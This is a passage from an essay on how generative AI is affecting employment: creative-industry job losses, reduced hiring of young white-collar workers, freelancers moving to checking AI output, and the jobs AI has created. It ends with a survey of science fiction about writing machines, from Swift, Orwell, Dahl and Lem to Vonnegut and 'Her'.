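After the turning point, Growiec and colleagues, like Kording and Marinescu, would subsidise physical capital. Before it, they would tax the buildings and machinery that Kording and Marinescu want to build up in advance. Growiec and colleagues also find that a universal basic income would not change their conclusions, because it would not alter the pay gap between the two kinds of work.

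Restrepo is more concerned with who owns the computers. He suggests either paying everyone a universal income from the gains or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Neither policy would make people feel needed. He writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that in a world where AI can do everything "we would not be missed".

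In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. With slower investment and smaller gains from each automated task, compensation could use up 84 percent of the extra GDP. Korinek and colleagues note that when Chinese imports displaced American factory workers, compensation mostly did not happen by itself.

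## Where workers have gone so far, and whether that work is menial

Employment figures for the four years since chatbots and image generators reached the public come mostly from the United States. They give a fairly good count of the jobs that have disappeared, but a poor record of what happened to the people who held them. This makes it hard to test the sixth premise, that displaced workers move into physical work and that this work is menial.

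### Creative jobs

In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) calculates that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Media employment had previously fallen this fast for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there was no recession this time. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total. Written publishing lost over 70,000, but newspapers and magazines had been cutting staff for decades. The losses in broadcasting, streaming and graphic design are more unusual.

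Politano doesn't claim to know how many of these jobs AI took. Media companies say little about their use of AI, because audiences might object and admitting to it could weaken their copyrights. He says jobs may also have been lost because Hollywood studios merged, companies moved production abroad, and audiences turned to people who make videos for social media. He thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing.

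Fortune's own count gives similar totals. *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout* (Gioino, 2026) reports about 189,000 jobs lost in film, sound recording, broadcasting, streaming and publishing. Film and sound recording lost 120,000 of these between August 2022 and August 2026, a fall of 27 percent. Performing arts and spectator sports gained about 67,000 jobs over the same period.

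Social media could also explain the contrast between screen and stage, because people who watch amateur videos instead of television may still go to concerts. The timing also points to causes other than AI. Employment in film and television production peaked in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and writers and actors went on strike in 2023. In Los Angeles, shooting days fell from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025. About 41,000 film and television workers there left the industry between 2022 and 2024, when AI video was still a poor substitute for a film crew. AI is a more plausible cause of the past year's losses, since the tools are now much better and the strikes are long over.

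Richard Florida, the urbanist who coined the term "creative class" in 2002, told Gioino that he was not sure Politano's numbers were right. He expects AI to make some creative work more valuable. Florida divides work into manual, cognitive and social, and thinks AI is automating manual and cognitive work while making social work more valuable. Social skills cluster in big cities, so he expects cities such as New York to gain.

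The growth of live entertainment fits Florida's view, but New York has lost a quarter of its film jobs. He also assumes that social skills are hard to automate, which is doubtful for any social task that people can do by typing.

The 67,000 new jobs in performance and sport could employ at most about a third of the people who lost creative jobs, and many of the new jobs would not suit them. Politano recalls that when file sharing and then streaming made recorded music cheap, musicians came to rely more on concerts and merchandise. Animators and copy editors have no similar live work to turn to.

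### People who were never hired

Office work has shrunk more widely. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 rate. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) attributes these figures to an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, an organisation that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

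The researchers say that employers are mostly failing to hire these workers rather than laying them off. The person typically harmed is therefore a graduate who never becomes a copywriter and may never know that AI had anything to do with it. The researchers add that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the gap.

The 4.4 million other jobs are not evidence of a mass move into manual work either. By this definition, white-collar jobs make up only about a fifth of American employment, so the rest must include a lot of skilled and professional work as well as cleaning and cooking.

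Young people have felt the change most. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as customer service and software development, fell by 19 percent compared with the least exposed jobs, such as nurses' aides and repair workers. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) cites this figure from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

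Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public records from 21 states. They compared the 20% of industries most exposed to AI with the rest, for younger and older workers. The table converts their results into percentages. The last figure follows from the others but is not in their paper.

| Change in employment, 2021–22 to late 2025 | Exposed industries | Other industries |
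|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

Among older workers, exposed industries did slightly worse than the others. If the gap had been the same for younger workers, their employment in exposed industries would have grown by about 4 percent. Instead it fell by 13 percent, leaving it about 16 percent lower than it would have been.

AI may not be the reason. Meng and Chen found shortfalls of about 15 and 18 percent in the years around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before chatbots. Employers may hire fewer beginners whenever they are nervous. But older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those earlier periods, which did not happen this time. A second set of public data gave a shortfall of 12 percent or 2 percent, depending on how Meng and Chen weighted different occupations. They conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to AI.

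According to McKinsey Quarterly, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York blame remote work for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because beginners are harder to train at a distance.

The table's figures for ages 22 to 24 show that the newest workers are entering different industries from those who came before them, but not that anyone left a screen job for hands-on work. Someone who was 23 in 2022 was 26 by late 2025, so the figures describe different people at the start and the end.

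### Freelancers and the move from producing to checking

Freelance websites record job offers and payments, so changes in demand can show up there sooner than in employment surveys. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, offers of writing and coding work on a leading site fell by 21 percent compared with more manual tasks. Offers of image work fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites these results from a study by Ozge Demirci and colleagues. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a wider review, reports that demand fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, and rose for AI-related skills.

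*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) reports that Xiang Hui and colleagues found that contracts and earnings both fell for freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI. Experienced freelancers with top ratings were hit at least as hard as everyone else, and possibly harder. This may be because a high rating assures clients that a stranger will deliver competent work, and that assurance is worth less when AI can give every client a competent draft.

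Hasan interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh in mid-2025, most of them students. Sixteen said that AI was replacing freelance work, but 11 of the 16 expected the losses to fall on others, such as beginners or freelancers in different fields. One said that AI would replace "those who cannot do anything".

The freelancers were less reassuring about prices. One said that a community of freelancers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but that designers now charge $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then online templates and AI. Another said that clients who want a lower price tell her, "I can do this with AI, too." The client does not have to prove it, so work can lose value because of what people believe AI can do. Only three of the 30 freelancers described pressure on prices directly, so the interviews show how it can happen but not how often.

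Freelancers who keep their clients may be doing different work. Rajpal argues that clients now produce a first draft with AI, notice that it sounds like a machine or contains mistakes, and hire a person to fix it for less than they used to pay for original work.

Whether this leaves the freelancer worse off depends on how long the corrections take. Suppose a writer used to earn $100 for an article that took four hours, or $25 an hour, and now gets $40 for correcting an AI draft. If that takes an hour, the writer earns more per hour than before but needs more clients to fill the week. If every fact needs checking and the job takes two and a half hours, the pay falls to $16 an hour. Clients are likely to underestimate the time, because a fluent draft looks nearly finished even when it is wrong.

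Rajpal also expects deskilling, in which workers lose a skill, or demand for it falls, because a machine takes over the hard part of a job. Freelancers learn mostly by doing paid work, so a writer who spends the week removing errors from AI drafts is not practising how to structure an argument or find a story. As AI improves, there will be fewer errors to remove, and the writer may be left with neither the checking work nor the old skill.

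Translators went through this change earlier. Many moved from writing their own translations to correcting machine drafts, which agencies pay less for. But professional associations publish guidance on translators' rates, which most other online freelancers lack. Rajpal's argument about writers and programmers rests partly on interviews that are still under way, so it is more useful as an account of some freelancers' experiences than as a measure of the whole market.

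Some salaried staff also spend more time checking AI output. The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* (2026) quotes a retail director who had to check AI-produced information against her own research and then hold meetings about the problems.

### Following people to their next job

In February 2026, The Guardian's *The Big AI Job Swap* described professionals who had left their careers for traditional trades. They included writers, editors and law graduates, according to a summary in TBS Graduates' *From offices to workshops*. The new work felt more secure, but it often paid less, had tougher conditions and meant giving up a long-held ambition. These cases closely match the fear, but reporters looking for people who have switched to trades will find some even if such moves are rare.

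Yoder also describes Keon Davis, who was studying marketing when he saw ChatGPT automate tasks from his summer internship, such as writing outreach emails. He now teaches eight- and nine-year-olds at a New York City school and enjoys it. He changed direction partly because of AI, but teaching is neither manual nor menial work.

Some overall figures fit these stories. Enrolment in Teach for America, the programme Davis joined, rose by 43 percent from 2022 to 2025. The number of Americans aged 24 and under in registered apprenticeships rose by 20 percent from 2022 to 2024. Chang and Akinwalere report in *Time to retrain?* that in Britain, hiring of workers born in or after 1997 for construction and trades rose by 16.8 percent in the year to January 2026.

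None of these figures shows what the newcomers did before or why they came. A 19-year-old who becomes an apprentice electrician may never have wanted an office job, and builders may be hiring more because older tradespeople are retiring. Yoder writes that researchers have produced "scant information" on how many people are retraining because of AI.

The most useful figures on individual moves, used by Korinek and colleagues, show that few people who changed jobs left the cognitive occupations. These figures predate chatbots, but if the pattern still holds, most displaced office workers will stay in office work, perhaps for less money. When basic design work became scarce, for example, one of the Bangladeshi freelancers moved from graphic design to academic writing, which AI can also do.

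Changing jobs can leave workers worse off even when the new job is decent. Goldman Sachs researchers found that workers displaced by earlier technologies had lower earnings and less job security over the next ten years than people who had never been displaced, according to a newsletter from Whiteboard Advisors. Some of the gap may have had other causes, because displaced workers can differ from other people in ways that also lower their pay.

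The evidence does not settle where people displaced by AI have gone, but tracking careers over time could provide better evidence. The Burning Glass Institute and New York University tracked 1.3 million mid-career professionals over 25 years and found that about 24 percent had gone at least five years without a promotion or a meaningful raise, according to CBS News' *Nearly 1 in 4 white-collar workers is stuck in a mid-career stall*. The same method could show what happened to illustrators and copywriters after 2022 and what they earned.

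Until somebody does this, the sixth premise remains unproven. The available evidence fits a mass move into manual work less well than it fits some people staying in their field on worse terms and others never entering it.

### The jobs AI has created

So far AI may have created more jobs than it has destroyed. Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026) quotes a September 2026 estimate by The Economist that AI has created around a million American jobs, while employers have blamed it for roughly 200,000 lay-offs since mid-2023. The new jobs include building data centres and power plants, working for AI start-ups and labelling data. Unemployment was 4.1 percent, lower than in almost 90 percent of months over the past half-century. In 2026, employers announced about 16,000 AI-related job cuts a month, around 1 percent of all the workers they let go.

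But lay-off counts leave out people whom employers never hired, so they understate the losses. If AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute estimates, it has destroyed more jobs than The Economist thinks it has created. Both figures depend on guesses about what would have happened without AI. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* (2026) adds that jobs that come from new technologies are hard to capture in standard statistics.

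Workers' own accounts are mixed. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an August 2026 YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, 6 percent said they had got a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Three percent of about 160 million workers would be nearly 5 million people, many times the number of lay-offs that employers have blamed on AI. Either workers blame AI for losses that had other causes, or employers are not admitting how often they replace people with it.

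Programmers are the strongest counterexample to the fear that AI will leave people the menial jobs. AI now writes much of their code, yet their share of American employment is close to its highest ever (Smith, 2026, *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*). They spend more time deciding what the AI should build, checking its work and fitting it into products. When AI made code cheaper to write, companies wanted more software. It is doubtful that demand for novels or advertising pictures will grow in the same way, because people have only so much time to read and look at them.

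The people losing work also cannot easily move into the new jobs, for example from administrative assistant to data scientist or electrician. Since January 2023, employment has fallen by about 10 percent among customer-service workers and 15 percent among administrative assistants. Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists have added about 730,000 jobs above trend since 2022.

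The consultancy McKinsey expects this mismatch to continue. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, project that automation could remove the equivalent of 36 million American jobs over the next decade and that growth could create more than 40 million. About 60 percent of job growth could be in the best-paid two fifths of jobs, mostly in healthcare, construction and management. More than 70 percent of the decline could be in the worst-paid two fifths, including jobs in office support and retail sales.

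If that is right, the economy will lose menial jobs and gain good ones, the opposite of what people fear. But these figures are projections from a model by McKinsey, a consultancy that makes money by advising companies on this kind of change. Ramírez and colleagues also estimate that 11 million people may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Nearly half would face large skill gaps, lower wages or a need for extra qualifications. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential.

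The pay in recent hiring is less encouraging. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, argues against celebrating the market for workers without degrees, since over a third of the jobs in a widely praised monthly report were in low-wage sectors such as food service. He also notes that unemployment is about 4.7 percent among people with no college education and 2.7 percent among graduates. The article is an opinion piece, and its job figures cover only one month. Still, a displaced worker who needs money soon is more likely to find a job in a restaurant than in one of McKinsey's growing professions.

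Low-status work for graduates isn't new either. A year after graduating, half of those who finished a bachelor's degree between 2012 and 2021 were in jobs that did not require one, according to The Washington Times (2026). An illustrator who waits tables in 2026 may be doing what many art graduates did before image generators existed.

### Five jobs and four measures

The table rates five jobs on pay, autonomy, skill and social standing, the four measures of menial work. The ratings are rough judgments about typical conditions in the United States.

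| Job | Pay | Autonomy | Skill | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Very high | High | Very high | Very high |
| Electrician | Above average | Fairly high | High | Mixed |
| Care aide | Low | Moderate | Higher than the pay suggests | Low |
| Checker of AI text | Very low to very high | Usually low | Varies widely | Usually low |
| Courier directed by an app | Low | Low, apart from choosing hours | Fairly low | Low |

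Physical work does not have to be menial by any of these measures. Surgeons, for example, spend hours on their feet working with their hands, and few people would call surgery a step down from writing advertisements.

Electricians do well on every measure except social standing. Data centres advertise wages for installation and maintenance jobs about 40 percent higher than for comparable work elsewhere, according to figures from the job site Indeed quoted by Slashdot. Carrie Charles, who runs a staffing firm, told Fortune (2026) that demand for electricians and technicians had surged. But many people avoid the trades because of the physical demands and a "lingering stigma", according to an Allwork.Space article about a plumbing student in London. The standing of the trades may rise if office work becomes less secure, since people respect a job partly for what it pays and how hard it is to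 get.

But becoming an electrician takes years. Wangers (2026), in *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of This*, objects that advice to "learn a trade" ignores how hard it is, financially and emotionally, to start again. A 45-year-old copywriter with a mortgage would have to live on an apprentice's wage and compete with teenagers for places. The physical jobs that are good by most of these measures are therefore the hardest for displaced workers to get.

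Work as a care aide, helping old or disabled people wash, dress and eat, is easier to get without long training. The pay is low, but the work is not simple. An aide has to lift a frail man without hurting either of them, notice that he is more confused than yesterday and persuade him to drink something. Much of this is emotional work, which people fear AI will take over. If a care home gave residents chatbots for company and cut the time aides had for conversation, the aides would be left with the washing and lifting, and their work would become more menial without their changing jobs.

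Care workers' low pay also depends on political decisions, because governments fund much of the care. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Whether displaced workers saw these jobs as menial would depend largely on the wages.

People who check AI text work at a screen, but their jobs can be more menial than an electrician's. A freelancer who removes stock phrases from AI articles has no say over the subject, the argument or the structure, and is easy to replace. The freelancer cleans up after AI has done the creative part, which is very close to what Maciejewska complained about. The fear could therefore come true for some writers even if robots soon took over all the laundry.

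But checking can also be expert work. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) gives the example of a former paralegal who knows enough contract law to spot a clause an AI has invented. Hasan's freelancers described clients who build 60 or 70 percent of a software project with AI and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. The Jamaica Gleaner reports that AI companies hire experienced professionals to check their systems' work, and that these jobs vary in skill and pay.

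Radiologists are the best-paid example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Hospitals now use AI tools that flag possible tumours and help draft reports, yet there is a shortage of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports. An ageing population has added to demand. Radiologists and freelance editors may both spend the morning correcting a machine's draft, but a hospital needs a qualified person to take responsibility for a diagnosis, while almost anyone can offer to edit a blog post.

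### Work that software directs

Some people now step in when a machine can't do a task, as with Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan and the household robot NEO. A graphic designer Hasan interviewed said many clients now send her an AI-generated idea as the brief, which she then has to redo. In each case, whether the person's job is interesting depends on what work is left after the machine has done what it can. Picking up awkward parcels all day probably isn't interesting, but the designer may still have creative work to do.

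Courier work is the clearest example of software doing a manager's job. A typical delivery app offers a courier one job at a time, for a fee it has calculated, and gives the courier a short time to accept. The app then suggests a route, tracks the trip and collects the customer's rating. Couriers can usually choose when to log on, which many value, but once they are working they decide very little. If they think a rating is unfair or a fee too low, they may have no supervisor who knows them and can change it.

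The same software makes the job easier to learn. A courier once had to know the city and plan an efficient round, but now anyone with a phone and a bicycle can start work. Satellite navigation deskilled taxi driving in the same way. Deskilling also explains why the four measures often fall together. When software does the planning, the courier loses autonomy and no longer needs the skill, and a company that can replace its couriers quickly has little reason to pay them more.

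Companies could also manage people this way outside delivery work. A company whose writers now check AI drafts could send them the drafts one at a time, set a fee and a time limit for each, and have another program score the corrections. The writers would then have as little control over their work as the courier. An electrical firm could use similar software to assign and time repairs, and its electricians would lose some control over their day. But they would keep their skill and probably most of their pay, because the firm couldn't replace them with untrained workers.

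## Science fiction in which machines write, console and give orders

Machines that write commercially and software that directs workers appeared in fiction long before companies built either. In *R.U.R.*, *Star Trek* and *I, Robot*, art and feeling belong mainly to people, at least at first. But machines do the writing in another tradition, which is nearly two centuries older than *R.U.R.* Later authors added machines that comfort people, win their votes or give them orders.

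### A machine-made song and a line of washing

The clearest early picture of the swap is in George Orwell's *1984* (1949). From a rented room, Winston Smith watches a woman hang nappies on a clothes line while she sings a sentimental song that has been popular in London for weeks. A machine called a versificator composed the words "without any human intervention whatever". Joanna Maciejewska complained about the same division of work 75 years later, with machines doing the writing and people doing the laundry.

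Orwell was not quite consistent about the versificator. In an earlier chapter it composes whole songs, but here it composes only the words, so a person may have written the tune. The singer's voice also turns the "dreadful rubbish" into something almost pleasant.

Machines write novels in Orwell's London too. Winston's lover, Julia, works in the Fiction Department, where she runs and services the electric motor of a novel-writing machine. She likes working with her hands and doesn't care much for reading. A Planning Committee decides what each novel should be, and a Rewrite Squad touches up the result. Julia once worked in the section that makes pornography, which rearranges the same six plots.

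The ruling Party still gives some creative work to people. Winston rewrites old newspapers to match the Party's current version of events, and once invents a dead war hero to fill a gap. This work is his greatest pleasure in life. A colleague with a talent for rhyme rewrites poems that have become politically unacceptable. The Party uses machines to make songs and pornography for the working class, whose opinions hardly matter to it, and people to produce the forgeries that have to be exactly right.

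A banned book that Winston reads later describes the swap in one sentence: "The fields are cultivated with horse-ploughs while books are written by machinery." The Party could make life easier but chooses not to, because people with comfort and leisure might start to think for themselves and see no need for rulers. This reason is unrelated to Moravec's paradox. Maciejewska likewise blamed people's choices about what to automate rather than the difficulty of automating it.

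### Machines that write for a living

In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), a professor at the academy of Lagado has built a frame twenty feet square, filled with wooden blocks that have words pasted on every side. Forty pupils turn iron handles to jumble the blocks. Thirty-six of them then look for three or four words in a row that might form part of a sentence, and the other four write these down. The professor promises that even the most ignorant person could write philosophy, poetry or law this way "with a little bodily labour". So far he has several large volumes of broken sentences. The pupils supply the manual labour for a machine that composes text, although they also have to notice when the words make sense.

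In Roald Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), Adolph Knipe, an engineer who helped build a giant calculator, writes stories that nobody will publish. He accepts that a machine can't have an original thought, but reasons that because grammar follows strict rules, a machine supplied with words and plots could write the sentences. According to Open Culture's *When Roald Dahl Wrote a Story Predicting the Rise of ChatGPT* (2026), he wants revenge on the magazines that rejected him. He makes the economic case to his boss, Mr Bohlen, that stories are a product like carpets or chairs, and that nobody cares how they are made.

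Knipe's machine writes a short story in thirty seconds, in any style the operator selects. A novel takes fifteen minutes and needs more skill, because the operator controls the humour and pathos with handles and foot pedals, as Chiang describes. Knipe then offers authors a "golden contract", which pays them for the use of their names if they never write again. Within a year the machine produces half the fiction published in English. The narrator turns out to be a struggling writer who has not signed. He listens to his nine hungry children crying and prays for the strength "to let our children starve".

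Real machines were much cruder at the time. McCray's *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?* describes how Christopher Strachey, a computer scientist at Manchester, got a computer to write love letters by choosing at random from about 70 words. The letters contained sentences such as "You are my loving adoration."

In Fritz Leiber's novel *The Silver Eggheads* (1962), people two centuries from now read "wordwooze", a soothing prose that nobody can read twice. Two-storey computers called wordmills produce it. The public worships writers without knowing that they only dust the machines, according to Black Gate's *The Silver Eggheads* (2018). Glenn (2010), in *Eggheads (6)*, calls them actors who help to sell books whose plots come from market research. The writers eventually smash all the wordmills so that they can write for themselves, but discover that they don't know how. Their publishers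 turn to the preserved brains of thirty twentieth-century writers. Robots write fiction for other robots, who are too proud of being conscious to dull their minds with wordwooze.

Damon Knight's "Down There" (1973) is less well known, but Kirschenbaum, in *Fictional Devices*, thinks Knight may have foreseen the age of ChatGPT most clearly. A writer named Norbert sits in a grey cubicle and writes one or two stories a day with an IBM computer, which offers him menus of plots and settings and suggests sentences for him to edit. He complains that the computer is hopeless at expanding an idea, but he knows he is lucky to have the job.

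Most of these machines write badly or blandly, but the one in Stanisław Lem's "Trurl's Electronic Bard" (1965) is a great poet. It produces only doggerel until its inventor, Trurl, installs "self-regulating egocentripetal narcissistors" (English translation, quoted in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wordmills*). Trurl's rival then demands a love poem in the language of higher mathematics and gets an excellent one. Poets come to compete with the machine and lose. The bad poets go home untroubled because they cannot tell good verse from bad, but the good ones understand that they have been beaten, and several kill themselves. Magazine editors are pleased because the machine can supply a poem of any length and uses thousands of pseudonyms.

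In Isaac Asimov's "Galley Slave" (1957), a manufacturer offers a university a robot to take over what TV Tropes calls "mental drudgery", such as proofreading, marking and writing reports. Simon Ninheimer, a sociologist, sues when the book it proofread for him is published full of errors that the robot seems to have added. But he had ordered the robot to add them, hoping to discredit it. He explains that proofreading was only the first step, and that robots would go on to search the sources, write the text and perhaps draw the conclusions, leaving scholars to decide what to tell the robot to do next.

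In the short film *Real Artists* (2017), based on a story by Ken Liu, a young film-maker at a job interview learns that an AI called Big Semi makes all the studio's films. The studio still needs people, but mainly for their emotional reactions. Big Semi shows versions of each film to viewers wearing sensors on their wrists and temples, then adjusts the story until their emotions follow the intended course. According to Graham, the studio repeatedly erases the viewers' memories so that their reactions stay fresh.

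### Machines that love, comfort and win votes

Kurt Vonnegut's "EPICAC" (1950) is about a military computer that writes love poetry. Its operator, a mathematician, wants to marry a colleague who finds him unromantic. He explains love and poetry to the computer and passes off its poems as his own, and she agrees to marry him. But the computer has fallen in love with her too. When the operator says that she cannot love a machine, it burns itself out overnight, leaving enough anniversary poems for 500 years.

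In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore Twombly writes other people's intimate letters for a living. He dictates them to a computer, which prints them in imitation of the customer's handwriting. He has written some couples' letters for years. He falls in love with Samantha, the operating system on his computer, who sorts his emails, corrects his letters and composes piano music. Without telling him, she sends a selection of his letters to a publisher, who accepts them.

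Samantha could presumably write the letters herself, but Theodore keeps his job. She threatens his idea of love instead. She admits that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them, but insists that this does not make her love him less. Theodore's distress fits Anat Perry's argument that attention means little if the listener gives up nothing to offer it.

In Tanith Lee's novel *The Silver Metal Lover* (1981), machines have taken most jobs, and the state income is too low to live on comfortably. A company then launches robots that work as performing artists and lovers, and a lonely 16-year-old girl falls in love with one that plays music.

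Frederik Pohl, who wrote "The Midas Plague", also imagined a machine that wins votes. In "Servant of the People", reprinted in *Midas World* (1983), a human congressman running against a robot mayor trusts that voters will always want a human touch. According to Graham, the robot appeals to the crowd just as well and can swap in a new data module whenever it needs more knowledge. It promises to free people from the chore of choosing their leaders. The congressman also fails to notice how many of his constituents are now robots.

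### Machines that leave people the low work

Kurt Vonnegut worked for the manufacturer General Electric before writing *Player Piano* (1952), which depicts automation across the whole economy. In the novel, engineers recorded the movements of Rudy Hertz, an expert machinist, on a tape that now runs the lathes without him. One of the engineers, Paul Proteus, explains that the first industrial revolution devalued muscle work, the second devalued routine mental work, and a third may be devaluing human thinking.

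Only people with high test scores can become engineers or managers. Most other men have to choose between the army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, which everyone calls the "Reeks and Wrecks". In one scene, a large Corps crew holds up traffic at a bridge to fill one small hole. A visiting foreign ruler keeps mistaking these men for slaves, and his American guide keeps correcting him. Nobody goes hungry, but the men know their work is unnecessary.

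People still write novels in *Player Piano*, but book clubs survey their readers and accept only books that suit those readers' tastes. One author's manuscript is rejected because it is too long, too difficult and hostile to machines. The authorities order him into public relations, and he refuses.

In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), software takes over management first. A fast-food chain gives its staff headsets, and a program called Manna tells each worker what to do, one small step at a time. It may send someone to the toilets, tell them to pick up a cloth, then tell them which surface to wipe. The worker says "OK" after each step. The restaurants get cleaner and no longer need experienced managers. Other companies adopt the system, and their copies share records on workers, so somebody who loses one job may be unable to find another.

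Once robots can see well enough, they replace the workers too. Most Americans end up in bare government housing with nothing to do. The narrator gets out because his father had bought him a share in an Australian community whose members jointly own the robots and can live as they like.

The table compares the main works.

| Work | What machines take over first | Do the machines feel? | Their art | Who owns them | What people do next |
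|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gulliver's Travels* | Writing books | No | Nonsense | A professor | Turn handles and copy fragments |
| *1984* | Popular songs and novels | No | Cheap | The ruling Party | Maintain machines, rewrite, wash by hand |
| "EPICAC" | Military calculation | Yes | Inspired | The government | Take credit for its poems |
| *Player Piano* | Manual skill | No | None | Industry, under state planning | Join the army or a labour corps |
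| "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" | Magazine stories | No | Cheap | Two businessmen | Accept money to stop, or go hungry |
| "Galley Slave" | Proofreading | Unclear | None | A manufacturer that leases them | Give orders, in Ninheimer's prediction |
| *The Silver Eggheads* | Popular novels | Robots do, wordmills do not | Cheap from wordmills | Publishers | Pose as authors |
| "Trurl's Electronic Bard" | Poetry | It is at least vain | Inspired | Its inventor | Protest or despair |
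| *Manna* | Management | No | None | Companies, or everyone in Australia | Obey a headset, then live on welfare |
| *Her* | Secretarial work and companionship | Samantha says so | Piano pieces | A software company | Go on writing letters |
| *Real Artists* | Film-making | No | Tuned to please | A film studio | Provide emotional reactions |

### Which work went first

Swift, Orwell, Dahl and Leiber all imagined machines starting with writing, and Orwell, Dahl and Leiber were right that formulaic writing for a mass market would be the most exposed to automation. In experiments, AI competes best at short pieces of average quality, and buyers care least about who made anonymous copy and pictures. None of the four writers expected machines to solve famous mathematical problems within a few years of being able to write.

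Vonnegut has machines take over muscle work first, then routine office work and then thought. That order fits the history of automation up to about 2020 better than theirs does. His mistake was to have machines take over nearly all manual work before they took over thinking. In 2026 AI writes, designs and proves theorems, while robots still take minutes to fold a few towels. Brain came closer, because his Manna software can plan a restaurant's work long before any robot can wipe its tables.

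Asimov was partly right about the order in which machines would take over writers' work. Kirschenbaum notes that writers accepted spell checkers and similar tools long before AI wrote whole stories for them. But Ninheimer expected robots to keep doing the proofreading as they took over the writing, whereas some freelancers now correct what AI writes.

### Whether the machine has to feel

In Vonnegut's "EPICAC", the ability to write well comes together with feeling, and the computer falls in love. Dahl separated the two in his story, where Knipe's machine feels nothing and its operator adds pathos with a pedal. Dahl was right, at least about the effect on readers. People rate AI's comforting messages above many human ones, and developers did not have to give language models feelings to achieve this.

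*Real Artists* more closely resembles how developers work, since they train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. The machine does not need emotions of its own if it has enough information about other people's. Pohl's robot candidate also matches the evidence on persuasion surprisingly well. Its data modules give it an endless supply of facts, and AI's lead over human debaters seems to come largely from making more factual claims in the same time.

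Still, ratings of short messages don't show how people would react to the deception in the love stories. The woman in "EPICAC" thinks a man wrote her poems, and Theodore's customers let their families believe that they wrote the letters themselves. Neither writer says what would happen if the recipients found out. Experiments with labels suggest that some would value the words less, but the discovery could also make someone reconsider a marriage.

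### Whether the art is inspired or merely cheap

The machines' bad writing was usually the point of these stories. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, most writers who imagined writing machines were mocking other people's books as so lifeless that a machine might as well have produced them. Bridy, in *Coding Creativity*, reads Dahl's story partly as a satire on magazine editors, who already chose human stories by formula. Swift's target seems to have been the textbooks of his day. The joke only worked if the machines wrote badly, so these stories are not much of a forecast of how well real machines would write.

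A fine-tuned model can produce a novel's worth of text for a tiny fraction of what a writer would charge, as these stories predicted. But the stories were too pessimistic about quality, since even expert judges narrowly preferred the fine-tuned model's short passages to those of promising writers.

Lem's story has held up better in its account of who would be upset by machine poetry. The people most upset by his electronic bard are those who can recognise good poetry, and many of the trained writers in that contest were dismayed to learn which passages they had preferred. But nobody has shown that AI can write poems as great as those of Trurl's machine, so the story's main premise remains untested.

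Lem later took the idea further in an introduction to an imaginary history of machine literature (1973), where he described one computer that finishes a novel by Kafka and other computers whose work no human can understand. AI has not produced a literature like that. The closest thing may be the hundreds of correct mathematical papers that too few people have had time to absorb.

### Who owns the machine

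In most of these stories, a single owner or a small group controls the writing machines. Dahl's Knipe, for example, owns the only machine and wants to sell its stories to magazines. A few companies do own the strongest AI models in 2026, but they rent them to almost anyone, which has led to a flood of writing instead of the monopoly Dahl expected. In February 2023, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions because so many people were sending stories written by AI. Kirschenbaum recounts that its editor could not weed them out fast enough.

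Dahl's Knipe pays authors to give up writing because readers trust their names, but no AI company has offered novelists in general an income for doing so. Dahl also did not foresee that developers would train their machines on published books. Knipe stocks his machine with words and plots, whereas OpenAI's models learned from enormous numbers of published works. Prominent authors sued over this in 2023, as McCray describes.

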